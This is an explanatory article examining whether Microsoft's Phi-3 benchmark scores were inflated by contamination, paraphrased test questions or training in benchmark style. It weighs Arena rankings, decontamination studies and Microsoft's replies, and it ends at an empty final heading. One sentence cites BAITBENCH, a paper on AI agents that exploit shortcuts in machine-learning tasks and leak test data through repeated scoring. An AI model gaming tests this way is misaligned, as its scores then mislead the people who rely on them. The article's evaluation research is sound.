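# Benchmark contamination and overfitting in Microsoft's Phi-3 models: the doubts, Microsoft's answer and the evidence

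## Phi-3's benchmark scores and how such scores can mislead

Phi-3 is a family of small language models that Microsoft released in 2024. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually state its size as a number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Phi-3-mini, the first one released, has 3.8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. Yet it scores about as well as models more than ten times its size on many public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Since 2023, outside researchers have asked whether the Phi models' scores reflect ability, or whether the training data contained the tests or something close to them. Microsoft attributes the scores to the quality of the training data.

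### The Phi models

The Phi line began in June 2023 with phi-1, a model of 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python functions. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained it on about 7 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. About 6 billion came from web pages and code that the team had filtered for educational value. The rest was synthetic data (text written by a language model), here textbooks and exercises from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python functions to complete from a description, and beat most models ten times its size.

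Phi-1.5 followed in September 2023 with the same number of parameters. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to common-sense reasoning and grade-school mathematics, using almost entirely synthetic training data, and reported results comparable to those of models five times larger. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, came out in December 2023. Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* announcement said it matched or outperformed models up to 25 times larger on complex benchmarks.

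Microsoft released phi-3-mini on April 23, 2024, with a blog post, *Introducing Phi-3* (2024). Two larger models, phi-3-small with 7 billion parameters and phi-3-medium with 14 billion, followed in May. The Phi-3.5 series came out in August, and Epoch AI's *Phi-3.5-mini* page dates the release of its smallest text model to August 16. Microsoft also updated phi-3-mini in June 2024. According to its model card, *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct*, the update raised the model's score on one major benchmark from 68.8 to 70.9, so a score for "phi-3-mini" can refer to either version.

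### What Microsoft claimed

The central claim of the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), by Abdin, Aneja and colleagues at Microsoft, is that phi-3-mini rivals Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 in overall performance. Mixtral 8x7B is an open model from the French company Mistral AI with about 45 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 powered the original ChatGPT. Microsoft added in its launch post that phi-3-mini does better than models twice its size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the 20 benchmarks that Microsoft averaged. It includes Meta's Llama 3 8B as a comparison because that model is closer in size to phi-3-mini.

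| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 68.8 | 82.5 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| phi-3-small (7B) | 75.7 | 89.6 | 58.1 | 73.6 |
| phi-3-medium (14B) | 78.0 | 91.0 | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.5 | 77.4 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.5 | 64.7 | 82.2 | 66.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 72.8 |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to professional psychology, each with four options. A typical question asks which of four body cavities holds the pituitary gland. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 1,319 test questions, all grade-school arithmetic word problems. One gives the number of eggs a woman's ducks lay each day, the number she eats or bakes with and the price of an egg, and asks how much she earns from selling the rest. The arithmetic is easy, but the model has to carry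 out several steps in the right order. TriviaQA tests knowledge of unrelated facts, and the model has to supply the answer without a list of options.

Microsoft tested every model with the same internal software and few-shot prompts, which show the model several solved examples before the question. The GSM8K prompts included eight examples with the reasoning written out.

These figures support the claim for the average and for MMLU, where phi-3-mini comes within three points of both rivals. It leads on GSM8K, beating Mixtral by almost 18 points, but trails badly on TriviaQA. Abdin and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to a small model's limited capacity to store facts. They also removed some facts from the web data, such as the result of a particular football match, to leave more room for reasoning. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because phi-3-small has nearly twice as many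 parameters as phi-3-mini but scores six points lower on TriviaQA.

### Contamination, overfitting and training on the test task

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test questions or answers, verbatim or reworded, in a model's training data. Overfitting means scoring higher on a public benchmark than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, whatever the cause. Either can occur without the other. A test question that appears once among trillions of tokens may not affect the model's answers, and developers can tune a model to a benchmark without any of its questions entering the training data. Measuring overfitting requires new questions, so the company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of arithmetic problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty.

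Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's questions without containing them. The term comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), who do not consider such training malpractice. Their evidence that it affects scores comes from 56 base models, meaning models without later training as chat assistants. For the same amount of computation in training, models from after November 2023 outscored older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this training, the newer models' lead shrank to a small and statistically insignificant difference.

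A second experiment separated this effect from contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, on which newer models had no advantage. These tests usually count the completion a model rates most probable as its answer. When the researchers instead listed the options and had the models choose among them, as in MMLU, the newer models pulled ahead. Because the lead appeared only when the format changed, familiarity with multiple-choice tests explains it better than memory of the test questions. The experiment compared generations of models and did not single out Phi.

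Practice of this kind can raise a model's score on new questions as much as on the public ones. When it does, the model has become better at grade-school word problems and has not overfitted. But its score is then less reliable for comparing it with a model that had less practice, or for judging its reasoning in general.

### Four routes to a score above ability

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented problem: "Priya buys 4 trays of seedlings with 12 seedlings in each tray. Frost kills 9 of them, and she plants the rest in 3 equal rows. How many seedlings are in each row?" The answer is 13. Before the test, this question could influence a model in four ways.

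| Route | What would enter the training data | Would a search for matching text find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied test question | The seedling problem word for word, with its answer, on a homework-help page | Yes |
| Reworded test question | "Four trays hold a dozen young plants apiece. After a cold night kills 9, Priya sets out the others in 3 rows of the same length. What is the number per row?" | No |
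| Exercises in the benchmark's style | "A baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each, gives away 3 rolls and divides the others among 5 shelves. How many rolls go on each shelf?", and thousands more with worked solutions | No, since it contains no test question |
| Selection by score | Nothing from the test; developers keep whichever data mixture or saved copy of the model answers most such questions correctly | No |

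**Copied questions.** Benchmarks are public, and people repost them in forums, code repositories and study guides, which developers then collect along with the rest of the web. The standard remedy is decontamination, which means searching the training data for text that matches benchmark questions and removing it. Most searches look for n-grams (runs of consecutive words or characters) that appear in both texts. OpenAI used a run of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Either rule would flag a copy of the seedling problem.

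**Reworded questions.** Neither rule would flag the version with young plants and a cold night, although memorising its answer would also give the answer to the original. To test how much such rewording matters, Yang and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on paraphrases of the GSM8K test questions. The 13-billion-parameter version's GSM8K score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, and the 7-billion version's rose from 14.6% to 86.7%. This is a worst case, because the team paraphrased the test deliberately and checked that each paraphrase would escape detection. It still shows that a text search can find nothing even when a score is grossly inflated.

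Synthetic data can include reworded benchmark questions by accident. The model that generates the data was trained on much of the web, benchmarks included, and may reproduce a question in other words when a developer prompts it for exercises. In CodeAlpaca, a public set of 20,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of the benchmark. The example they print is a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. This beginner's exercise is so common that the model could have produced it without training on HumanEval, but the benefit to the score is the same.

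Yang and colleagues used a better search, which first retrieved the training items closest in meaning to each test question and then had GPT-4 judge whether any was a paraphrase. This method was nearly always right on reworded MMLU questions in three subjects, while a search for matching ten-word sequences found none of them. Some developers now routinely combine such checks. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes exact matching, near-duplicate retrieval and a comparison of meaning against 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K.

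**Exercises in the benchmark's style.** The baker's problem shares no sentence with Priya's, and its answer is 9, but both are solved by multiplying, subtracting and then dividing. Training a model on such problems is training on the test task, which is hard to distinguish from contamination. Yang and colleagues point to two GSM8K problems, one from the training set and one from the test set, that pose the same puzzle about three people's ages with different names and numbers. They leave open whether such a pair should count as contamination.

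Phi-1 is a documented case of training data that resembles a benchmark. Its last stage of training used about 880,000 synthetic exercises, each of which described a Python function and left the code to be completed, the same format as HumanEval. That stage raised the model's HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%. Gunasekar and colleagues searched the exercises for 13-word overlaps with the benchmark and found four, all coincidental. They also compared the meaning and structure of the code, and found close matches for between 71 and 116 of the 164 problems, depending on how close a match had to be. When they retrained the model without the near matches, it still beat a much larger rival, so resemblance does not account for the whole score. These results are not evidence about Phi-3, whose training data is different and far larger.

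**Selection by score.** Developers often train trial models on several data mixtures, score each model on benchmarks and keep the best mixture. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count this as implicit training on the test task and cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* hints at the same practice. In it, Abdin and colleagues observe that some benchmark scores improved much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion, and suggest that the mixture may need further work for the larger model. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes repeated scoring on the same test as a leak that bypasses the data.

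Part of what developers gain this way is luck. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score about 1.1 points too high or too low by chance. HumanEval is much shorter, and the typical error at 50% accuracy is nearly 4 points. Gunasekar and colleagues saved phi-1 every 1,000 steps during its last 6,000 steps of training and kept the best copy. If they chose it by HumanEval score, and if six equally good copies had independent errors, the chosen copy's score would be about 5 points too high on average. Successive copies of one model share most of their errors, so the true figure would be lower. Luck is minor on GSM8K, where a training mixture that drifts towards word problems over many rounds of selection could matter much more.

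### Why the doubt attaches to Phi

Every large developer faces these problems, but Phi draws more suspicion than most because its scores are unusually high for its size. Larger models trained on more text generally do better, so a small model that keeps up with them needs an explanation. The model may have learned more efficiently from better data, or it may have been exposed to the tests, and either could produce the same scores on MMLU and GSM8K. The two explanations also overlap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training sets with a reputation for high quality may owe much of their advantage to containing more material that resembles the tests. Microsoft selects text for its "educational" value, and such text plausibly includes many exercises with answers.

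Searching the training data would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but outsiders cannot run even a 13-word search, because Microsoft published Phi-3's parameters and kept the data proprietary. Yang and colleagues could find paraphrased test questions in CodeAlpaca because anyone can download it. Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct data summary card* lists broad categories, such as publicly available documents "selected for quality" and synthetic "textbook-like" text, and puts the amount of text at between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. The technical report gives the amount for phi-3-mini as 3.3 trillion tokens, but describes the web portion only as coming from various open internet sources. Microsoft had already withheld some details of how it generated phi-1's synthetic data, for what Gunasekar and colleagues called proprietary reasons.

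When it announced phi-2, Microsoft Research conceded that many public benchmarks might leak into training data, referred readers to its decontamination study for phi-1, and recommended judging a model on concrete uses. Because the models' parameters are published, outsiders can run their own check by testing the models on questions written after Microsoft trained them.

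## The case that the scores overstate the models

### Satire and the phi-1.5 dispute

Doubts about Phi's scores predate Phi-3. Li and colleagues published their report on phi-1.5 in September 2023, and within days Rylan Schaeffer released a satirical paper, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*. Its abstract describes a model with 1 million parameters called phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"), which is trained only on benchmarks, fewer than 100,000 tokens in all, and scores perfectly on them. The title mocks the *Textbooks Are All You Need* papers, in which Microsoft credited Phi's results to small amounts of carefully chosen text, a description that also fits a set of test questions.

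The joke illustrates how a perfect score can mean nothing if the training data is secret. Schaeffer tested none of Microsoft's models and wrote it seven months before Phi-3 came out, so it is not evidence about any real model. It still became a stock reply. In a Hacker News thread on the *Phi-3 Technical Report* in April 2024, one user answered a list of Phi-3's benchmark averages by quoting Schaeffer's title.

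In the same month as the satire, Susan Zhang, who had helped train Meta's OPT language models, posted tests of phi-1.5 on Twitter. In her examples, the model solved mathematics problems formatted as in the benchmark but made mistakes when she changed the format slightly. Zhang took this as a sign of memorisation and called on Microsoft to release the training data. The phi-1.5 team replied publicly, but Microsoft kept the data private.

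Zhang's posts are stronger evidence than the satire because they reported tests of a real model, but the results have another possible explanation. Phi-1.5 learned almost entirely from synthetic text, and Microsoft's model card recommended using it with question-and-answer, chat or code formats. A small model trained on such a narrow range of text could fail on an unfamiliar layout without having memorised anything. Keeping the layout and changing the numbers is a better test of memorisation. If frost kills 12 of Priya's 48 seedlings instead of 9, the number in each of the three rows falls from 13 to 12, and a model that still answers 13 is probably recalling the original. Individual examples also don't establish a failure rate, and these concern phi-1.5, whose training data differed from Phi-3's.

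Critics of phi-1.5 raised a subtler concern about the 20,000 topics its developers selected as starting points for the synthetic training text. If those topics overlapped heavily with the subjects of the benchmarks, the model could have been trained on the test task, getting extensive practice for the benchmarks without seeing any of their questions.

### What users said about Phi-2 and Phi-3

Phi-2 already had a reputation for disappointing its users when Phi-3 came out, and many of the complaints in the Hacker News thread are about the older model. One user called Phi-2 the clear worst of 20 models. Another found that it did badly on tasks slightly different from those in the benchmarks, and suspected overfitting to the type of task but not leaked data. This user had blamed Phi-2's small size until Google's similarly small Gemma 2B seemed to work well. A third pointed out that Phi-2 had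 not been trained as a chat assistant, so its poor conversation was no reason to doubt its scores. Phi-3 did have that training, so complaints about Phi-2 are limited evidence about Phi-3.

On April 23, 2024, the day Phi-3 was released, the blog post *llama/phi-3, scaling laws, and the benchmarking conundrum* (2024) described it as either a "benchmarkmaxxing" outlier or a genuine innovation. Its author thought the MMLU score looked "crazy" for the amount of computation used in training, but had not yet tried the model.

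A week later, *Phi 3 and Arctic*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reported that people on Twitter and Discord were accusing the Phi team of training on the test set "again", as they had after Phi-2. Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, agreed that the models were outliers when he plotted MMLU scores against training computation, but he did not think cheating was the best explanation. He argued that Phi models learn from textbook-like material, and that textbooks contain much of the knowledge and formatting that a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU requires. He also predicted that Phi-3's rating on Chatbot Arena was "highly unlikely" to match its gain on MMLU.

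### Phi-3 in human-preference rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings. Since visitors write their own prompts, a model cannot earn a high rating by memorising a fixed set of answers, although developers can tune its style to please voters.

Lambert's prediction was correct. According to *score 240517* (2024), a compilation of ratings from mid-May, the version of phi-3-mini that accepts long inputs was rated 1053, compared with 1154 for Llama 3 8B and 1114 for Mixtral 8x7B. The gap persisted as votes accumulated and Microsoft's larger models were added to the site. The table below pairs each Phi-3 model with another company's model with almost the same MMLU score.

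| Phi-3 model (MMLU) | Comparison model (MMLU) | Ratings on hard prompts, October 2025 | Overall ranks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3-mini, April 2024 (68.8) | Llama 3 8B (68.4) | 1147 and 1214 | 401 and 347 |
| phi-3-mini, June 2024 (70.9) | Mixtral 8x7B (70.6) | 1170 and 1206 | 392 and 360 |
| phi-3-small (75.7) | Mistral Medium (75.3) | 1183 and 1231 | 376 and 350 |
| phi-3-medium (78.0) | Mixtral 8x22B (77.8) | 1208 and 1238 | 359 and 343 |

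The MMLU scores come from an Arena leaderboard table that connorchenn posted in *Upload leaderboard_table_20240716.csv* (2024). It lists Llama 3 8B at 68.4, while Microsoft measured 66.5. The ratings come from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), with margins of error between 6 and 11 points. The ranks, out of 427 models, come from Arena (2026).

Every Phi-3 model trails its counterpart on the Arena by more than the margins of error, but the differences are moderate. Phi-3-mini's 67-point deficit means that voters who express a preference would choose Llama 3 8B over it about 60% of the time. Phi-3-medium's 30-point deficit means it would lose about 54% of such contests.

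These rankings count against Microsoft's central claim that phi-3-mini rivals Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5, at least for conversation. Arena ranks the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at 356 and Mixtral at 360, and the Phi-3 model that ranks close to them is phi-3-medium, which has almost four times as many parameters as phi-3-mini. The mismatch between benchmark scores and Arena rankings also extends beyond MMLU. Epoch AI's *phi-3-mini 3.8B* page ties phi-3-mini with Llama 3.1 8B on an index that combines results from many benchmarks, but Arena visitors place Llama 3.1 8B 38 ranks above even the improved June version of phi-3-mini.

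A more favourable reading is that phi-3-mini was good for its size, though its benchmark scores made it look as capable as a good large model. When it first appeared on the leaderboard, saishf pointed out in *Lmsys Leaderboard Update! Impressive MMLU Scores* that it was the best model of its size and ahead of the first chat versions of Google's Gemma and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

### Explanations other than contamination

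Phi-3 is not the only model to combine a high MMLU score with a low preference rating, the pattern one would expect from contamination. In the table that connorchenn posted, Falcon 180B, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and an Nvidia version of Llama 2 70B have MMLU scores from 68.0 to 71.3. On hard prompts, LMArena rates these three much larger models from 2023 between 1120 and 1170, about the same as phi-3-mini, though with margins of error of roughly 20 to 40 points. MMLU evidently predicts only loosely how people will rate a chat model, and Phi-3's deficit depends partly on which models it is compared with.

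Poor instruction-following is one plausible cause. In *Lmsys Chat Arena*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user found phi-3-mini's answers sometimes astonishingly good. The user blamed its low rating on unwanted additions and lectures about proper language. This is one anonymous opinion, but Microsoft's June 2024 update gives it some support. Microsoft made the update by training the chat assistant further, and the model's rating on hard prompts rose by 23 points, about a third of the original gap to Llama 3 8B. Its MMLU score rose by only two points. Removing contamination could not have caused the rise in rating, since both versions share the same initial training.

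Human taste in presentation may also account for part of the larger Phi-3 models' deficit in the Arena. Arena-Hard, an automated test, uses difficult prompts from Arena visitors but has a version of GPT-4 judge the answers. In the results connorchenn posted, phi-3-small scores 29.8 against Mistral Medium's 31.9, and phi-3-medium scores 33.4 against Mixtral 8x22B's 36.4. Both differences are within the margin of error. The long-input version of phi-3-mini still trails Llama 3 8B, with 15.4 against 20.6. However, a model acting as judge has biases of its own.

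Phi-3's weak factual recall, visible in its TriviaQA scores, would also lose it votes, because a voter who asks about a minor historical figure will notice a wrong answer. This weakness is less visible on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because a model can often rule out wrong options without being able to produce the right answer itself.

Some early complaints may have stemmed from the software that ran the model. One Hacker News user who tried Phi-3 at launch gave it search results and a question, and it generated more search results and a new question. The model could be at fault, but the same thing can happen when chat software fails to detect the marker that ends a model's answer. The model then keeps writing and often makes up the user's next turn.

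Finally, the Phi method may produce models that are better at benchmarks than at conversation. Lambert's point about textbooks implies this. The blogger Sean Goedecke made a similar argument when OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models, which he said might as well be called Phi-5. He argued that synthetic data suits a company that wants high benchmark scores and no embarrassing behaviour, and has less need for the model to be useful. His essay is about OpenAI's motives and doesn't include any tests of Phi-3.

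The rankings support the claim that Phi-3's benchmark scores exaggerate its usefulness as a chat assistant. They cannot show that it had seen the tests, or even that it overfitted, because Arena prompts are not new versions of MMLU questions. Scale AI did test models on new versions of arithmetic benchmark questions, using GSM1k. Its summary of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) listed Phi among the affected models.

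### Checks for leaked test data

In May 2024, two developers, Deshwal and Chawla (2024), looked for leakage in Phi-3 itself. In *PHUDGE*, they trained phi-3-mini to grade other models' answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The model did so well on some grading benchmarks that they suspected it had already seen the test data. On two test sets, its grades correlated with GPT-4's at 0.93 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

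To check whether Phi-3 had already memorised the answers, Deshwal and Chawla compared versions in which further training could change different amounts of the model. In the most restricted version, they left Phi-3's parameters unchanged and trained only a small added component that converts the model's internal state into a grade. This version should have done well if Phi-3 had memorised the answers, but it did worst, and results improved when they let training change more of the model. They concluded that the ability probably came from their own training, though they called the result only a "hint".

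Deshwal and Chawla's other results fit this explanation. The trained model did best on test sets resembling its new training data, and its correlations on three other comparisons were only 0.37 to 0.41. It also chose the better of two answers 97% of the time on a benchmark published after Phi-3's release, although that benchmark extends the same collection they trained on. However, the check covers only grading benchmarks, not MMLU or GSM8K, and the small added component may fail to extract text that the model has memorised.

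*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study of newer models, showed that much more direct evidence of contamination is possible. The researchers gave four Chinese base models several solved examples and a test question, then let them continue writing after they had answered. A base model will normally generate new questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether the models instead reproduced other items from the benchmark. They counted a match only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing.

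| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | GSM8K items reproduced | MMLU items reproduced | Average score, before and after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 78.0 and 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | under 0.1% | 79.9 and 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 80.0 and 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 6.9% | 85.2 and 68.6 |

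In one case, Baidu's model solved a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example", which coincidence cannot explain. The adjusted average across 20 benchmarks counts every reproduced item as wrong and moves Baidu's model from first place to last. This average probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those items without having seen them.

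The researchers did not test any Phi model, so their results don't show whether Phi-3 was contaminated. They do show that evidence of contamination can be much stronger than what sceptics have produced about Phi-3. The Hacker News user reported that Phi-3 tended to invent a new question, but this would have been evidence of contamination only if the question had come from a benchmark. If the experiment were repeated on Phi-3, the results would be hard to interpret, because Microsoft released only versions with chat training, which makes a model less likely to continue a list of test questions. A negative result would also not rule out contamination by reworded questions, because the matching rule excludes them.

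## Microsoft's case for its training data and its scores

### Leaving out trivia to make room for reasoning

Microsoft attributes Phi-3's scores to leaving facts of little general use out of the training data, which reserved the small model's limited capacity for reasoning. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* says that a page with one day's Premier League football result might be good training data for one of the largest models but wastes space in a model as small as phi-3-mini.

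Microsoft calls its goal the "data optimal regime", meaning that it looks for the text that best suits a model of a given size. Developers planning a training run usually decide instead how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Microsoft says in a footnote that "optimal" is an aspiration and that it does not claim to have found the best mixture.

Phi-3's training had two phases. The first used most of the training text, mainly web pages that Microsoft had filtered for educational value, to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined the most strictly filtered of those pages with synthetic data meant to teach logical reasoning and specialised skills. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* mentions only "some" synthetic data in this phase. However, the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), which describes Phi-3's 14-billion-parameter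 successor, says that most of the data in Phi-3's second phase was synthetic text.

Microsoft's researchers also explain why a model might learn more from synthetic text than from human writing. A person who writes up the solution to a mathematics problem may put the final answer first, having worked it out elsewhere. A model learning to predict the next word of that solution has to produce the answer before any of the reasoning. A solution written by a language model usually goes step by step, so each step follows from the text before it.

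To support its approach, Microsoft plotted MMLU errors against model size for four Phi models and Meta's Llama 2 family. The comparison is weak evidence. The Llama 2 models were all trained on the same data, but the Phi models span three generations with different data, so the chart mixes the effect of size with that of newer data. MMLU scores also cannot show that the data is good if the dispute is whether the data inflated those scores.

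Phi-3's low TriviaQA scores are better evidence, because a model should do badly on a trivia test if its developers removed trivia from its training data, as Microsoft says it did. Abdin and colleagues tested the effect of the data more directly by training a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text. It scored 2.2 points higher than phi-3-medium on GSM8K and 12.1 higher on HumanEval, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA. The synthetic text included sources that Phi-3's did not, so some of the gains may come from those. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of data can greatly reduce factual recall in a model of almost the same size.

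Microsoft suggests compensating for this weakness with a search engine and shows phi-3-mini correcting a wrong answer about the Winter Olympics once it has search results.

The TriviaQA scores are also evidence against the crudest accusation, that Microsoft trained Phi-3 on the tests themselves, since that would probably have raised its TriviaQA score too. They are not evidence against training on exercises that resemble a benchmark, because such exercises can teach a model to solve word problems but cannot supply the thousands of unrelated facts that TriviaQA tests.

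### How Microsoft ran the tests

The *Phi-3 Technical Report* lists several precautions against a biased comparison. Microsoft used the same software for every model and set the temperature to 0, so that a model always produces its most probable next token. It also did not adjust the prompts for Phi-3, even though it had found that adding two hash signs before the word "Question" noticeably improved phi-3-mini's results on many benchmarks.

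That restraint makes the published scores more credible as a comparison. The finding also shows that phi-3-mini is sensitive to how a question is laid out, as critics had said of phi-1.5.

Outsiders cannot rerun Microsoft's internal tool, but a later test suggests that the tool did not consistently favour Phi-3. For the Phi-4 report, Microsoft retested phi-3-medium with OpenAI's public evaluation software. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 78.0 to 77.9. Its HumanEval score rose from 62.2 to 67.8, and its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell from 53.1 to 44.6.

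None of these precautions addresses contamination. A model that has memorised an answer can give it under perfectly fair test conditions.

### Microsoft's replies to the contamination charge

The *Phi-3 Technical Report* describes no decontamination. Its section on weaknesses discusses factual recall, languages other than English and safety, but not the possibility that test questions were in the training data. Microsoft may still have searched for them. Abdin and colleagues say they improved the decontamination process for Phi-4 "compared to previous Phi models", which implies that at least some earlier models had one. Without a description, nobody outside Microsoft can judge how thorough any decontamination of Phi-3 was. The company's detailed replies concern phi-1 and Phi-4.

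After finding close matches between phi-1's synthetic exercises and HumanEval, Gunasekar and colleagues removed the matching exercises and retrained the model. To measure similarity, they converted each piece of code into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance between the lists. They also compared the structure of the programs, ignoring names and comments. In the most aggressive version, they removed 354,000 of the 879,500 exercises. The table compares the results with those of StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters to phi-1's 1.3 billion.

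| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without similar exercises | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| 116 with a similar exercise in the original data | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

About three-quarters of the exercises' contribution to phi-1's score remained. Some of the loss may simply be due to having fewer exercises. Microsoft concluded that contamination, even loosely defined, does not explain phi-1's performance.

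The result is good evidence that near-copies were not the main source of the gain, but weaker evidence that phi-1 was better at programming than StarCoder. The retrained model solved six more problems than StarCoder, a gap that could be due to chance, and StarCoder did slightly better on the 48 problems without a similar exercise. The roughly 525,000 remaining exercises still had HumanEval's format, so the experiment did not remove the effect of training on the test task.

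To test Phi-1, a separate team with no access to its training exercises or the final model wrote 50 new problems in HumanEval's format. They were told to invent tasks unlikely to appear in real programs or coding exercises. One problem asks for a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops small values and removes duplicates. GPT-4 then graded each solution from 0 to 10.

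| Model | HumanEval | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 51% | 52% |
| phi-1 before the exercises | 29% | 37% |
| StarCoder | 34% | 51% |
| CodeGen-Mono (16.1B) | 29% | 38% |
| Replit (2.7B) | 22% | 37% |

The two columns use different scales, because GPT-4 gave partial credit and HumanEval does not, but the differences between models are still informative. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score on the new problems as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but the difference is one point, compared with 17 on HumanEval. Partial credit may have narrowed the gap, or practice in HumanEval's style may have raised phi-1's score on that benchmark more than its general ability to write code. But the exercises also helped with unfamiliar problems, raising the score from 37% to 52%.

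Li and colleagues do not mention any search for benchmark questions in phi-1.5's training data. They report that a version trained only on filtered web pages and code scored below 3% on GSM8K, while phi-1.5, which was trained mostly on synthetic text, scored 40.2% by writing short programs to find the answers. Either better training material or exposure to problems like those in the test could explain the difference.

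Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC-10 and AMC-12, American school mathematics contests held after they had finished collecting training data. They ran the test only after settling the details of training, so they could not have tuned the model to it. Maginative's news article *Phi-4* reports that the model averaged 91.8 out of 150 over four contest papers and 100 runs, compared with 89.8 for Google's much larger Gemini Pro 1.5. The lead is worth about a third of a question per paper, but even a tie would be impressive for a 14-billion-parameter model.

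The test of Phi-4 on new contest questions is Microsoft's best reply to the charge of contamination, because the model cannot have memorised questions that were unpublished when it was trained. The result supports the company's claim that Phi-4's 80.4% on MATH did not come from leaked questions. The support is indirect because the contests and MATH differ in difficulty and format, so the test does not measure the gap between old and new questions. The result is also not direct evidence about Phi-3, whose 14-billion-parameter version was trained on different data and scored 44.6% on MATH when tested with the same software.

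Microsoft also took some care to avoid choosing Phi-4's training data by public test scores. Its developers relied heavily on PhiBench, an internal set of original questions. They also compared data mixtures on eight public benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, but rejected a mixture that averaged 0.8 points higher than their final choice because they wanted more web text to improve factual knowledge.

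### What decontamination can miss

The main objection to these replies is that a search for matching text misses reworded questions. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for a function that finds the two closest numbers in a list, and an exercise in Phi-1's training data asks for the two closest holes on a line. The descriptions share few words, but the same program solves both.

Gunasekar and colleagues found this pair by comparing the structure of the code. Prose has no structure that is as easy to compare, so the method would be hard to apply to arithmetic word problems. Abdin and colleagues, writing for Microsoft about Phi-4, concede that standard matching methods do not catch rephrased questions, which leaves "some uncertainty about the true extent of generalization".

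More recent work on synthetic textbooks has the same limitation. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated 686,000 textbooks with language models and removed those that shared 13-word sequences with benchmark questions. The search flagged only about 0.07% of the text, so they consider verbatim leakage an unlikely explanation for their results, but that conclusion does not extend to paraphrases.

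Their experiment nevertheless offers some evidence about paraphrased test questions. Tao and colleagues trained versions of one model that differed only in the books, which made up 8% of the training text. The model scored 88.0% on GSM8K with synthetic textbooks and 82.5% with ordinary books. A third version, trained on the same synthetic text with every section as a separate document, scored 81.6%. Its training text would have included any reworded test questions too, so they are unlikely to explain the 5.5-point advantage of complete textbooks over ordinary books. The researchers trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be chance, and the average gain over ordinary books across 28 benchmarks was 1.1 points. The results support the general idea that synthetic textbooks can help without leaked questions, but the researchers did not examine Microsoft's data.

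A stricter search can also flag legitimate exercises, because no clear boundary separates them from reworded test questions. At the loosest setting used for phi-1, a HumanEval problem about rescaling numbers to lie between 0 and 1 matched an exercise about counting how many values fall into each of ten ranges. Removing everything that similar would remove much of what a programming course teaches.

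### Whether practice is teaching or inflation

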